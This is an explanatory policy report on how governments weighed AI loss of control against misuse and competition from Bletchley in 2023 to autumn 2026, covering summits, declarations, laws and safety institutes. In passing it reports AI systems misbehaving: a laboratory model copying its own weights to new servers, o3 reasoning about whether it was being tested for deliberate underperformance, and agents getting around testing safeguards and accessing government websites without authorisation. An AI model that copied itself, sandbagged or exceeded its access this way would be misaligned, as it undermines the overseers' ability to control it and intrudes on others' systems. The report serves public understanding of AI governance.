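# How governments have weighed AI misalignment against misuse and competition, 2023 to 2026

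## What would count as a government taking loss of control seriously?

Since 2023, governments have written declarations, laws and budgets for advanced AI with three concerns in mind: that AI systems might act against human intent and escape control, that people might use them to do harm, and that a rival country might get ahead. The weight governments give to each has shifted since November 2023, when the UK held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Observers disagree about whether governments now take loss of control more or less seriously, in large part because they count different things as evidence.

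Two publications from 2025 reach very different conclusions about the same governments. In August, Kraus (2025) argued in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that democracies had turned from AI's risks to its benefits. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, had just issued a statement on AI without the word "safety". The UK and the US had removed that word from the names of their AI institutes, and the European Commission had withdrawn a planned directive on AI liability. In November, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, saw attention to loss of control increasing "on both sides of the Atlantic". They pointed to a California law, a bill in the US Senate and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code by which AI companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Are we Doomed to an AI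 Race?* (2026) goes further and describes a fringe concern that became a mainstream political priority in under three years.

These accounts are compatible. Kraus looked mostly at statements, speeches and names, while Stix and colleagues looked at laws and drafts of laws. Kraus also used "safety" broadly, to include bias, election interference and job losses. When the UK institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, Kraus counted that as a retreat. It was one in this broad sense, but the institute could drop those topics and still work on loss of control. Kraus listed counterexamples, such as new state laws and joint testing by several institutes, but thought them "increasingly the exception rather than the norm".

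### The concerns defined

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded going to that spot and getting the coin equally, and the agent had learned the goal that the researchers did not intend.

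Loss of control is an outcome, which Bengio and colleagues define as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. In the clearest example, which is hypothetical, a system copies itself onto computers that its developer cannot reach and defeats every attempt to shut it down. In at least one laboratory study, a model did copy code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers when it had the opportunity. The researchers had told it that the weights were its own. This result falls far short of a model keeping itself running outside a laboratory.

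Misuse means that people use AI to do harm. AI companies have reported, for example, that state-linked hackers use AI tools in their attacks. Competition is the aim of leading other countries in AI, economically or militarily. At an event in July 2025 called "Winning the AI Race", President Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. Fuelle and Lang, in *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, date the turn towards national leadership to the start of 2025. Competition can worsen the hazards of AI, because organisations in a hurry have a reason to skimp on safeguards that are slow or expensive to build.

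Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. The coin agent was misaligned without any loss of control, and Stix and colleagues count ordinary malfunctions among the possible triggers of loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that view, people can lose control because AI disrupts something they depend on, even if no AI system gains any control itself. This is a reasonable worry, but the definition is too broad for judging governments, because almost any AI policy would count as attention to loss of control. The narrower definition from Bengio and colleagues is more useful for comparing governments.

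### Capabilities, propensity and opportunity

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the UK and the EU, nominated experts to advise on it, which makes it the closest thing governments have to a common reference. In its account, a loss of control scenario requires three conditions.

For loss of control to occur, an AI system must first have sufficient capabilities. Bengio and colleagues list several, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading monitoring and copying itself. It must also have a harmful propensity, meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that undermine control. Finally, it needs an opportunity, which depends on how critical the setting is where it is deployed, what it can reach and what it has permission to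 do. For example, a system with access to cloud computing could create new computing resources for itself, while a customer service chatbot could not. Governments can therefore address the problem by testing models, funding research into misalignment, or restricting what AI systems can access in places like power grids.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and how people will deploy them. They don't take a side or recommend policies.

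In February 2026 they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratories, and posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Part of that has since changed. In September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which said that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed one such case, in which its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

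Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It did not under Bengio and colleagues' definition, unless stopping the agents had become extremely costly or impossible. It probably did under the definition in Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill, cited by Stix and colleagues, which includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition. Even the Code of Practice and the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* differ on whether lost control is recoverable. They propose a scale running from "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain, through "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging but can be contained with difficulty, to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and means human extinction. Depending on where a law sets its threshold on that scale, a government may have several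 cases a year to deal with, or none until it is too late to respond.

### One test, two concerns

Sorting a government's work into misuse and misalignment is harder than it looks from the definitions, because the same capability can matter to both. A criminal can use a model that is good at exploiting software flaws to break into a hospital's network. A misaligned model with the same skill might break out of its developer's computers or resist attempts to shut it down. A test of hacking ability is therefore informative about both concerns, whichever one the government meant to study when it paid for the test.

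Researchers who classify policy documents face the same difficulty. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sorts 684 federal documents by the risks they address. One of its categories, dangerous capabilities, covers mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failure, so a document in that category could reflect any of these worries.

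People can also cause a loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that humans should have less of it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a policy memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argues that inside a government agency, a misaligned model with access to secrets can be hard to tell apart from a disloyal employee. It recommends adapting established measures against insider threats, such as continuous monitoring, to AI models. An agency could do this for ordinary security reasons without ever mentioning misalignment.

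Tests of propensity, which look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, are easier to assign to loss of control. In one test, evaluators gave OpenAI's o3 model questions about dangerous capabilities and told it that a high score might lead to the removal of those capabilities, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. In one sample, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that it was being tested for this. The result hardly affects the danger from terrorists, because they supply the bad intent themselves. So when a government pays for tests like this, it is fairly good evidence that somebody there is worried about loss of control.

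Testing whether models underperform on purpose isn't conclusive evidence that a government takes loss of control seriously. Deliberate underperformance also makes tests for hacking and weapons knowledge unreliable, so even an agency that cares only about misuse has some reason to look for it.

### Four measures of attention

Attention to loss of control can mean official statements, legal duties, institutions and funding, or enforcement. A government can be strong on one and weak on another, and each kind of evidence leaves something out.

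Statements are the easiest evidence for a government to produce and for a researcher to collect. A declaration shows what leaders were willing to sign in public, but it is weak evidence of what they will do next. Who didn't sign can be as informative as the text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signed by nine governments and nine companies, lists cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) misuse alongside "model misalignment, including loss of control". The UK signed it, but the US and China did not.

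Leaving the word "safety" out of a statement is weaker evidence that a government doesn't take loss of control seriously than not signing the statement at all. The G7 (2025) leaders left the word out but still called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI". Some government work may also be secret, and Hung and colleagues note that their collection may lack classified documents on national security.

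Counting documents is better than quoting them selectively, especially if the researchers also grade the detail. Hung and colleagues separated brief mentions of a risk from passages that set out measures and procedures. For every risk, no more than half of the documents that mentioned it had passages of the second kind. But their count includes proposals as well as enacted laws, and it gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. It also can't show whether a detailed measure works in practice. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study that includes reports by US state committees, treats such frequencies as "only a rough proxy of attention".

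Legal duties are harder to create than statements, because somebody has to draft them, win a vote and withstand lobbying. They also require particular companies to do specific things. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) must identify and report. A duty like that can remain in force after the politicians who passed it lose interest, but its existence doesn't show whether companies comply or whether complying is demanding. Bills and voluntary promises should also be counted separately from laws. In September 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a commitment at the White House that they called "morally binding". According to Görgen, it gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions, so it counts as a statement rather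 than a legal duty.

A government's institutions and budgets show whether it has funded the ability to act. A government AI safety institute employs technical staff who test the most capable models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release and by agreement with the developer. It also researches better ways to test and control these models and advises the rest of government, though most institutes cannot block a release. In 2023, the UK announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute. A budget is hard to fake and is stronger evidence than a change in an institute's name, but it rarely shows how much goes to each concern, such as misalignment or misuse. When one test serves two concerns, there may be no correct way to divide its cost between them.

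Enforcement is the most politically difficult measure, because it sets a government against companies it may also want to win the AI race. An investigation, an order or a fine shows that officials were willing to accept that conflict. A lack of cases is harder to interpret, because companies may be complying, the law may be new, or the regulator may have no interest in looking. Officials may also pursue a case involving a runaway agent under hacking law, and the records then won't list it under loss of control.

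These measures also change at different speeds, which partly explains why Kraus differs from Stix and colleagues. A government can change its language within weeks of an election. Laws take longer, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models go back to negotiations in 2023. Someone looking at Europe in the second half of 2025 could therefore see governments expressing less concern just as duties drawn up when they were more worried took effect.

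The strongest evidence is action that a government would have little reason to take if it worried only about misuse and competition. Examples include paying for propensity tests, obliging companies to report when a system evades its controls, limiting what AI systems may do in critical infrastructure, and requiring developers to be able to shut down models they use only internally. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised to have that last ability, but a promise is not yet action. A government that agrees with the sceptical experts might consistently take none of these steps, but it would be taking the question seriously only if it had looked at the evidence before deciding.

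### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **October 2023:** President Biden signs an order requiring AI developers to share safety test results with the US government.
- **November 2023:** Twenty-eight countries sign the Bletchley Declaration, and the UK establishes its AI Safety Institute.
- **May 2024:** AI companies make safety commitments in Seoul; China does not sign the declaration, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).
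- **February 2025:** The US and UK refuse to sign the Paris summit statement, as Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, reported.
- **June 2025:** G7 leaders issue their Statement on AI for Prosperity, and the US renames its AI Safety Institute.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts Senate Bill 53.
- **21 September 2026:** Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission call for human control of frontier AI.
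- **29 September 2026:** AI executives and President Trump sign the "morally binding" commitment.
- **9 November 2026:** Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Declaration.

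## What did governments agree about loss of control at Bletchley and Seoul?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 leaders issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI alongside the *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023). The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists seven groups of risks that developers should consider when they test their systems. Most concern misuse or harm to society, such as help with CBRN weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation, but one is the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

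A government that asks for tests of self-copying is at least partly concerned about loss of control. In *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, the Australian technology magazine Information Age went further and took the clause as tacit support for the view that AI may threaten humanity as nuclear war does. That reads a lot into one line, since the G7 leaders asked developers to "devote attention" to the listed risks "as appropriate", without specifying what a test should measure or which result should stop a release. The code may not have been very new to US companies. Kraus quotes Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser in the Biden White House, describing it as "built heavily upon" promises that leading companies had already made there.

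### The Bletchley Declaration

In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government limited the Bletchley summit's agenda to two categories of risk: misuse, and loss of control over advanced systems "that we would seek to be aligned with our values and intentions". It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other bodies, including the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7.

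On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government (2023) called a world-first agreement. The signatories include the US, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya, but not Russia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The Bletchley Declaration, which both the US and China signed, warned that substantial risks might come from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The second half of that phrase is a roundabout description of misalignment. The declaration also described a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, so its warning covered catastrophes that nobody wanted as well as attacks by terrorists and hackers.

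The declaration is much vaguer about how a loss of control could happen. It does not describe a system deceiving its developers, copying itself or resisting shutdown. The signatories named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of special concern, and in these it is easier to imagine a person causing the harm.

The signatories mostly promised to study the problem and keep talking. They would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. Each would also develop risk-based policies according to its "national circumstances", which could include safety tests and more expertise inside government. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for limiting dangerous capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". No signatory had to pass a law, fund an institute or restrict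 any company.

Participants went further in the closed sessions. Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, chaired one of the first day's eight roundtables, which dealt entirely with loss of control. According to the chairs' summaries, published by the UK government as *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the group thought current systems were fairly easy to control because they needed human prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world. They were unsure whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human control, but they found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future models. They also raised the possibility of restricting frontier AI more tightly, or even pausing some aspects of its development.

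Participants in the roundtable on misuse thought that GPT-4 and similar models already made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to carry out cyberattacks and design biological or chemical weapons. In 2023, misuse was therefore a small present problem that was likely to grow, while loss of control was a possible future one. The incidents that leaders described in September 2026 have since weakened that contrast.

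Some ideas at Bletchley would have required much more of companies. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists policies for future summits, including making voluntary promises legally binding, presuming certain models dangerous until their developers prove them safe, and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. The off-switch would directly reduce the opportunity for a loss of control. None of these policies appeared in the declaration.

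On the second day, a smaller group reached the most practical agreement. Ten countries and the EU, without China, met AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and they agreed to cooperate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), says the tests would cover "national security, safety and societal risks". That list does not include loss of control, though some of the same tests would be relevant to it.

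### Three texts from Seoul

South Korea and the UK hosted the follow-up summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, contains the leaders' declaration, its annex on safety science and a statement by ministers. Companies made separate commitments.

The same ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing plan at Bletchley issued the leaders' declaration at Seoul. It was weaker on loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and referred to a "broad range of risks", but mentioned neither misalignment nor misuse. They also supported AI safety institutes and, in the annex, stated an intention to connect them in an international network.

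Governments were still concerned about loss of control six months after Bletchley, though that text alone might suggest otherwise. In a statement the following day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", such as by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or replicating or adapting without explicit human approval. They also accepted "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of models that can act with a high degree of independence, and named meaningful human oversight as one safeguard.

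This is much more precise than "issues of control", and a regulator could test for several of these behaviours. The reference to propensity is also hard to explain as a concern about misuse alone.

The ministers recognised that AI might help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and could refer to two existing conventions and a UN Security Council resolution. They had no equivalent law to cite for models that evade oversight, and noted instead that governments needed more empirical data. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, also gave prominence to biological and chemical weapons by putting them in its opening summary. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, mentioned both dangers.

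The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without adequate safeguards. They stated an "ambition" to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. This was a weak obligation, but Bletchley had set no comparable task with a timetable.

China did not sign the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), although the UK's technology department told The Independent that the Chinese government was taking part in the wider summit. Brazil and Ireland, which were on the Bletchley list, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The US and China had therefore both endorsed the vague wording on control at Bletchley, but only the US had endorsed the specific wording at Seoul.

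A Chinese company, Zhipu, did sign the third text, the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government listed Zhipu among the 16 signatories, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. In the text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework before the summit in France. The framework would define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how the company chose that level, and set out what it would do if a model reached it. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below that level.

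On paper, this is the strongest promise from either summit, because keeping it could require a company to stop. It also covers development, with risk assessments before and during training "as appropriate". Covering development helps with loss of control, since a misaligned model could do damage inside its developer's own systems before any customer used it.

But the companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them. The commitments mention misuse but never loss of control or misalignment. A company could publish a framework that covers only biological weapons and hacking and still argue that it had met the commitments.

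More organisations had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Governments did not follow up on the commitments very well. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports complaints that the Paris summit's programme gave companies no clear opportunity to account for what they had promised.

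### Institutes, a network and a report

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley, and the institute's first task was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. Its original remit covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all, including the potential for loss of control", as the UK government put it in the chair's summary. The US announced its own institute around the same time. By the Seoul summit, Japan and Singapore also had institutes, the UK government noted in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

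In the Seoul annex, governments planned to share information about models, track safety incidents and build tests together. Six months later, on 21 November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya joined although it had not signed the leaders' declaration. The network's mission statement (2024) lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The statement does not single out loss of control or any other risk.

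The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* describes the network's work under that name, including a meeting in Seoul and a document on good practice in testing.

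The countries at Bletchley, including China, also agreed to support an independent scientific report on frontier AI. The UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, as the government set out in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). This became the *International AI Safety Report*, and an interim edition was ready for Seoul. According to the UK government's page for the report, the UK institute housed the secretariat, and the UK would keep providing one until the countries agreed on a permanent home.

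The report may be Bletchley's most useful result on loss of control, because each new edition can reflect new evidence, whereas a declaration records only what governments believed on one day. The report also kept a connection with China, which the Seoul ministers' statement did not. But governments are free to ignore its findings.

### Was this the high point of concern?

In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published with RUSI, a London security think tank, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Bletchley was unique. Governments there took seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that companies might build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Kraus likewise treats 2023 and 2024 as the cautious years.

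A wider range of countries agreed at Bletchley, but Seoul's wording on control was more precise. Neither summit created a legal duty, and the new institutes had only begun their work, so the case for calling either summit a high point is much weaker for law and enforcement than for official statements.

In late 2023, according to Kraus, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In a joint paper, they argued for self-regulation so that European companies could take part in "the global race of AI". All three had just signed the Bletchley declaration about catastrophic harm. The declaration required little of them, but they believed the law could cost their companies a great deal. The EU eventually adopted rules for these models and reused some of the declaration's wording on control in the act.

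Governments' concern about control never displaced their hope of economic gain. The Bletchley signatories began with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The Seoul ministers devoted separate parts of their statement to innovation and inclusivity. These passages make 2023 and 2024 look less like a period of alarm, but they don't show that the concern was insincere, because a government can want both to gain economically and to avoid a catastrophe.

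Some critics complained instead that the summits focused on distant dangers at the expense of present ones. Participants in the roundtable on AI in society described existing frontier AI as a threat to democracy, human rights and equality. Alexandra van Huffelen, a Dutch minister, wanted more voices from the Global South and warned of widening global divides, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Safety Summit Day one*. In reactions collected by the University of Oxford, one academic called hype harmful and asked for a broader conversation that the big technology companies could not capture, but still thought Bletchley "a good start". Ciaran Martin argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that "for all the carping" the summit had moved the world forward on safety.

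The UK replied that other organisations were already dealing with these harms and that one summit didn't have to cover everything. This reply has some merit. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, while no treaty covered loss of control. The US was among the first to sign the Council's treaty in autumn 2024, though Kraus notes that the US had sought exemptions for private companies. The Bletchley signatories had also included present harms in their text, calling fairness, privacy and bias "critically important".

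Ó hÉigeartaigh found discussion of current harms "notably muted" in Paris too, even though France had broadened the agenda. This suggests that the focus on frontier AI had not been holding that discussion back. Bruun and colleagues, however, report that long-standing critics of that focus welcomed Paris because it made room for topics such as the energy use of large models and their poor performance outside the English-speaking world.

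## Did international meetings after Seoul drop the subject?

Leaders mostly dropped the subject for about a year and a half. Loss of control hardly appeared in the texts they signed at summits in Paris, Alberta, New Delhi and Évian between February 2025 and June 2026. It came back in September and November 2026, in texts with fewer signatures. Scientists convened by governments kept writing about it throughout.

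### Paris, February 2025

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France hosted the next summit after Seoul and called it the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, whereas the UK had capped Bletchley at 100. President Macron wanted investment as well as agreement, and France announced more than €109 billion of it.

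About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI. Their priorities included widening access to AI, making it sustainable, making its effect on jobs positive and cooperating on governance. Neither misuse nor loss of control was among them. Their most concrete plans were a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study how AI affects the job market.

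CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents. This slightly overstates the change, because the signatories did want AI to be "safe", as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. But "safe" was one adjective in a list with "transparent" and "trustworthy", which is much less specific than the Seoul ministers' wording on models that evade human oversight.

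US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he makes four main points: American AI should remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. None of these is about loss of control. He did raise misuse, in a form closely tied to competition, when he criticised authoritarian regimes that use AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda.

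The best-known line of the speech, reproduced in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, is that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance added, in a caveat that drew less notice, that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, a sympathetic opinion piece). The caveat did not commit the US to any action.

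The US and the UK refused to sign the statement. The Law Gazette reported that the US gave no reasons. CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh's article for RUSI treats the objection to diversity language as widespread speculation. If these accounts are right, the US refusal had little to do with loss of control, and Vance's speech is better evidence of what the administration thought about that risk.

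The UK explained itself, and a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated the explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The UK agreed with much of the statement, but found it unclear on global governance and thought it avoided "harder questions around national security". Taken literally, the UK was complaining that the statement did too little about risk. But "national security" fits hackers and hostile states more easily than misaligned models, so this is only weak evidence that the UK was worried about loss of control.

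Others doubted the explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved opportunities to work closely with the US. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

According to RUSI, several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign the Paris statement. A government could decline because it found the statement too demanding or too weak, so the signatures are a poor guide to which governments were worried.

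### The G7 in Alberta, June 2025

Four months later, the G7 leaders promised to speed up the use of AI in government, help small businesses adopt it, meet its demand for energy and spread access to it in developing countries. The problems they acknowledged were mostly side effects of growth, such as pressure on electricity grids, insecure jobs in the creative industries and the exclusion of poorer countries. Kraus points out that they also left out deepfake fraud and AI-assisted biological threats. The leaders barely discussed either loss of control or misuse, so they had not replaced the first with the second.

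Kraus is right that the word "safety" never appears. "Safe" appears once, in the title of an action plan from the previous year. The leaders' use of the Hiroshima code of conduct is more informative than the missing word. In 2023 they had used the code to ask developers to consider whether models might copy themselves. In 2025 they presented the results of the Hiroshima process as a way to "grow business and consumer confidence and trust in AI adoption", and promised to make companies more aware of the code's reporting scheme. Nobody had withdrawn the clause on self-replication, but the leaders were now promoting the code mainly to reassure small firms that were thinking of buying AI.

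The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments on AI at the 2025 summit, up from 25 in 2024 and six in 2023. AI accounted for more than a third of all commitments the leaders made in 2025. The group contrasts that summit with the one in Charlevoix in 2018, also in Canada, where by its count 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks.

The contrast is real, but it doesn't measure concern about loss of control, because a third of the 2018 commitments promoted gender equality. Kraus thought the leaders at the same summit had mainly emphasised AI's benefits, so the figures also depend on what a reader counts as a commitment about risk.

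### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit produced the widest agreement of the series. The declaration, published by India's foreign ministry (AI Impact Summit, 2026), opens with the principle of welfare and happiness for all. Its seven pillars include skills, access to AI, scientific discovery and economic growth. The pillar most relevant to control of AI systems covers both their trustworthiness and their energy efficiency.

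The signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). They valued safety because people who trust AI are more likely to use it, whereas governments at Bletchley had treated safety as a way to avoid catastrophe. The signatories made no concrete commitments and only referred to voluntary initiatives.

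The US endorsed the declaration. ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026) carries an official release that names the US, the UK, China and France among 88 countries and organisations. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) confirms that every G7 member joined. Confusion about this probably arose because the participants met on 19 February but the announcement came on 21 February, so earlier reports could not include the final list. Totals range from the official 88 to the 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, which late endorsements would explain.

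The declaration required nothing of the US, so signing it does not show that the US had changed its position since Paris. At the same summit, the US gained India as a member of Pax Silica, a US-led alliance for semiconductor supply chains that is meant to counter Chinese AI efforts, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Fortune also describes two voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, which the Indian government announced separately from the declaration.

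### Évian and Geneva, summer 2026

At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure over lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes nine declarations from the summit, including one on protecting children online. In that declaration, the leaders supported age-appropriate chatbots and a coordinated response to AI-generated sexual abuse material.

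Misuse and safety were both back in the leaders' texts, but "safety" there meant the safety of children using the internet. Counting the word "safety" to track concern about AI would therefore show a recovery between 2025 and 2026 that had almost nothing to do with loss of control.

The other AI discussions at Évian were about supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. Sharing this information could help with loss of control if it covered systems that evade their operators as well as attacks by people. Tanner and colleagues also note that the leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, although its reporting scheme had been updated in May. About a week later, at a Pax Silica meeting in Washington, the US and 34 other countries signed a joint statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

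By contrast, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at least had control on its agenda. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society. One of the four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and another included human oversight of AI systems. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a global governance system and for controls on autonomous weapons. He warned the world not to "vibe-code" its future, a reference to writing software by describing it to an AI system and trusting the result.

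The US sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for an independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. In a later discussion hosted by Tanner and colleagues, some participants thought the dialogue had remained abstract, while others valued it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence global AI governance.

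Before the meeting, the UN consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, infrastructure and institutions they need for AI. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This is the most direct evidence that governments' priorities differ from everyone else's, but a government can rank capacity-building first and still worry about safety. Most UN members have no frontier AI company to regulate, so they can reasonably expect more from better access than from rules for models that companies build elsewhere. People who write to a UN consultation on AI are also not a random sample of the public. The result shows that most governments mainly wanted the UN to help them catch up.

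### The return in autumn 2026

Loss of control reappeared in a leaders' text in September, with the Finnish president's call for control of frontier models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counted six countries as signatories, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government published a version called the Paris Declaration, which lists nine countries and nine companies. Neither count includes the US, China, Google or Meta.

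The Paris Call names loss of control outright. Its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". The Call is clearer than the companies' Seoul commitments about what might go wrong, but it sets no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no shared point at which a company must stop.

Both Paris texts came from meetings that France hosted 21 months apart. About 60 countries signed the first, which omitted loss of control. The second covered it, but no more than nine governments signed. Similarly, the New Delhi declaration drew around 90 endorsements and contained very little on risk. None of these texts combines specific wording on loss of control with signatures from both the US and China.

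On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera (2026) reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Such a framework would go much further than the Paris Call, but Guterres cannot oblige any government to act. The timetable is also awkward, because the current mandate provides for no session after the second Global Dialogue, which the UN has scheduled for New York in May 2027.

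### What the experts kept writing

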